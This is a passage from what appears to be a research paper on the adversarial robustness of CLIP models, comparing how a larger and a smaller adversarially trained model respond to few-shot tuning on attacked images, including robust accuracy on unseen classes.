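The larger model is far less fragile. With no example photographs, it classifies more attacked images correctly than the smaller model does with 16 per class. The models also differ in patch size, and possibly in the details of their adversarial training, so the number of parameters might not explain the whole difference.

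Tuning on sixteen photographs per class raises the larger model's robust accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 14 for the smaller model. On unseen classes, the same tuning slightly lowers the larger model's robust accuracy, from 40.04% to 38.01%.

Larger-scale pre-training can therefore reduce fragility when it is adversarial, but ordinary CLIP is still fragile despite being trained on a huge amount of ordinary data. A user may no longer need photographs to define a class, but still needs them to train the defence. Classes without photographs depend almost entirely on the robustness of the pre-trained model.
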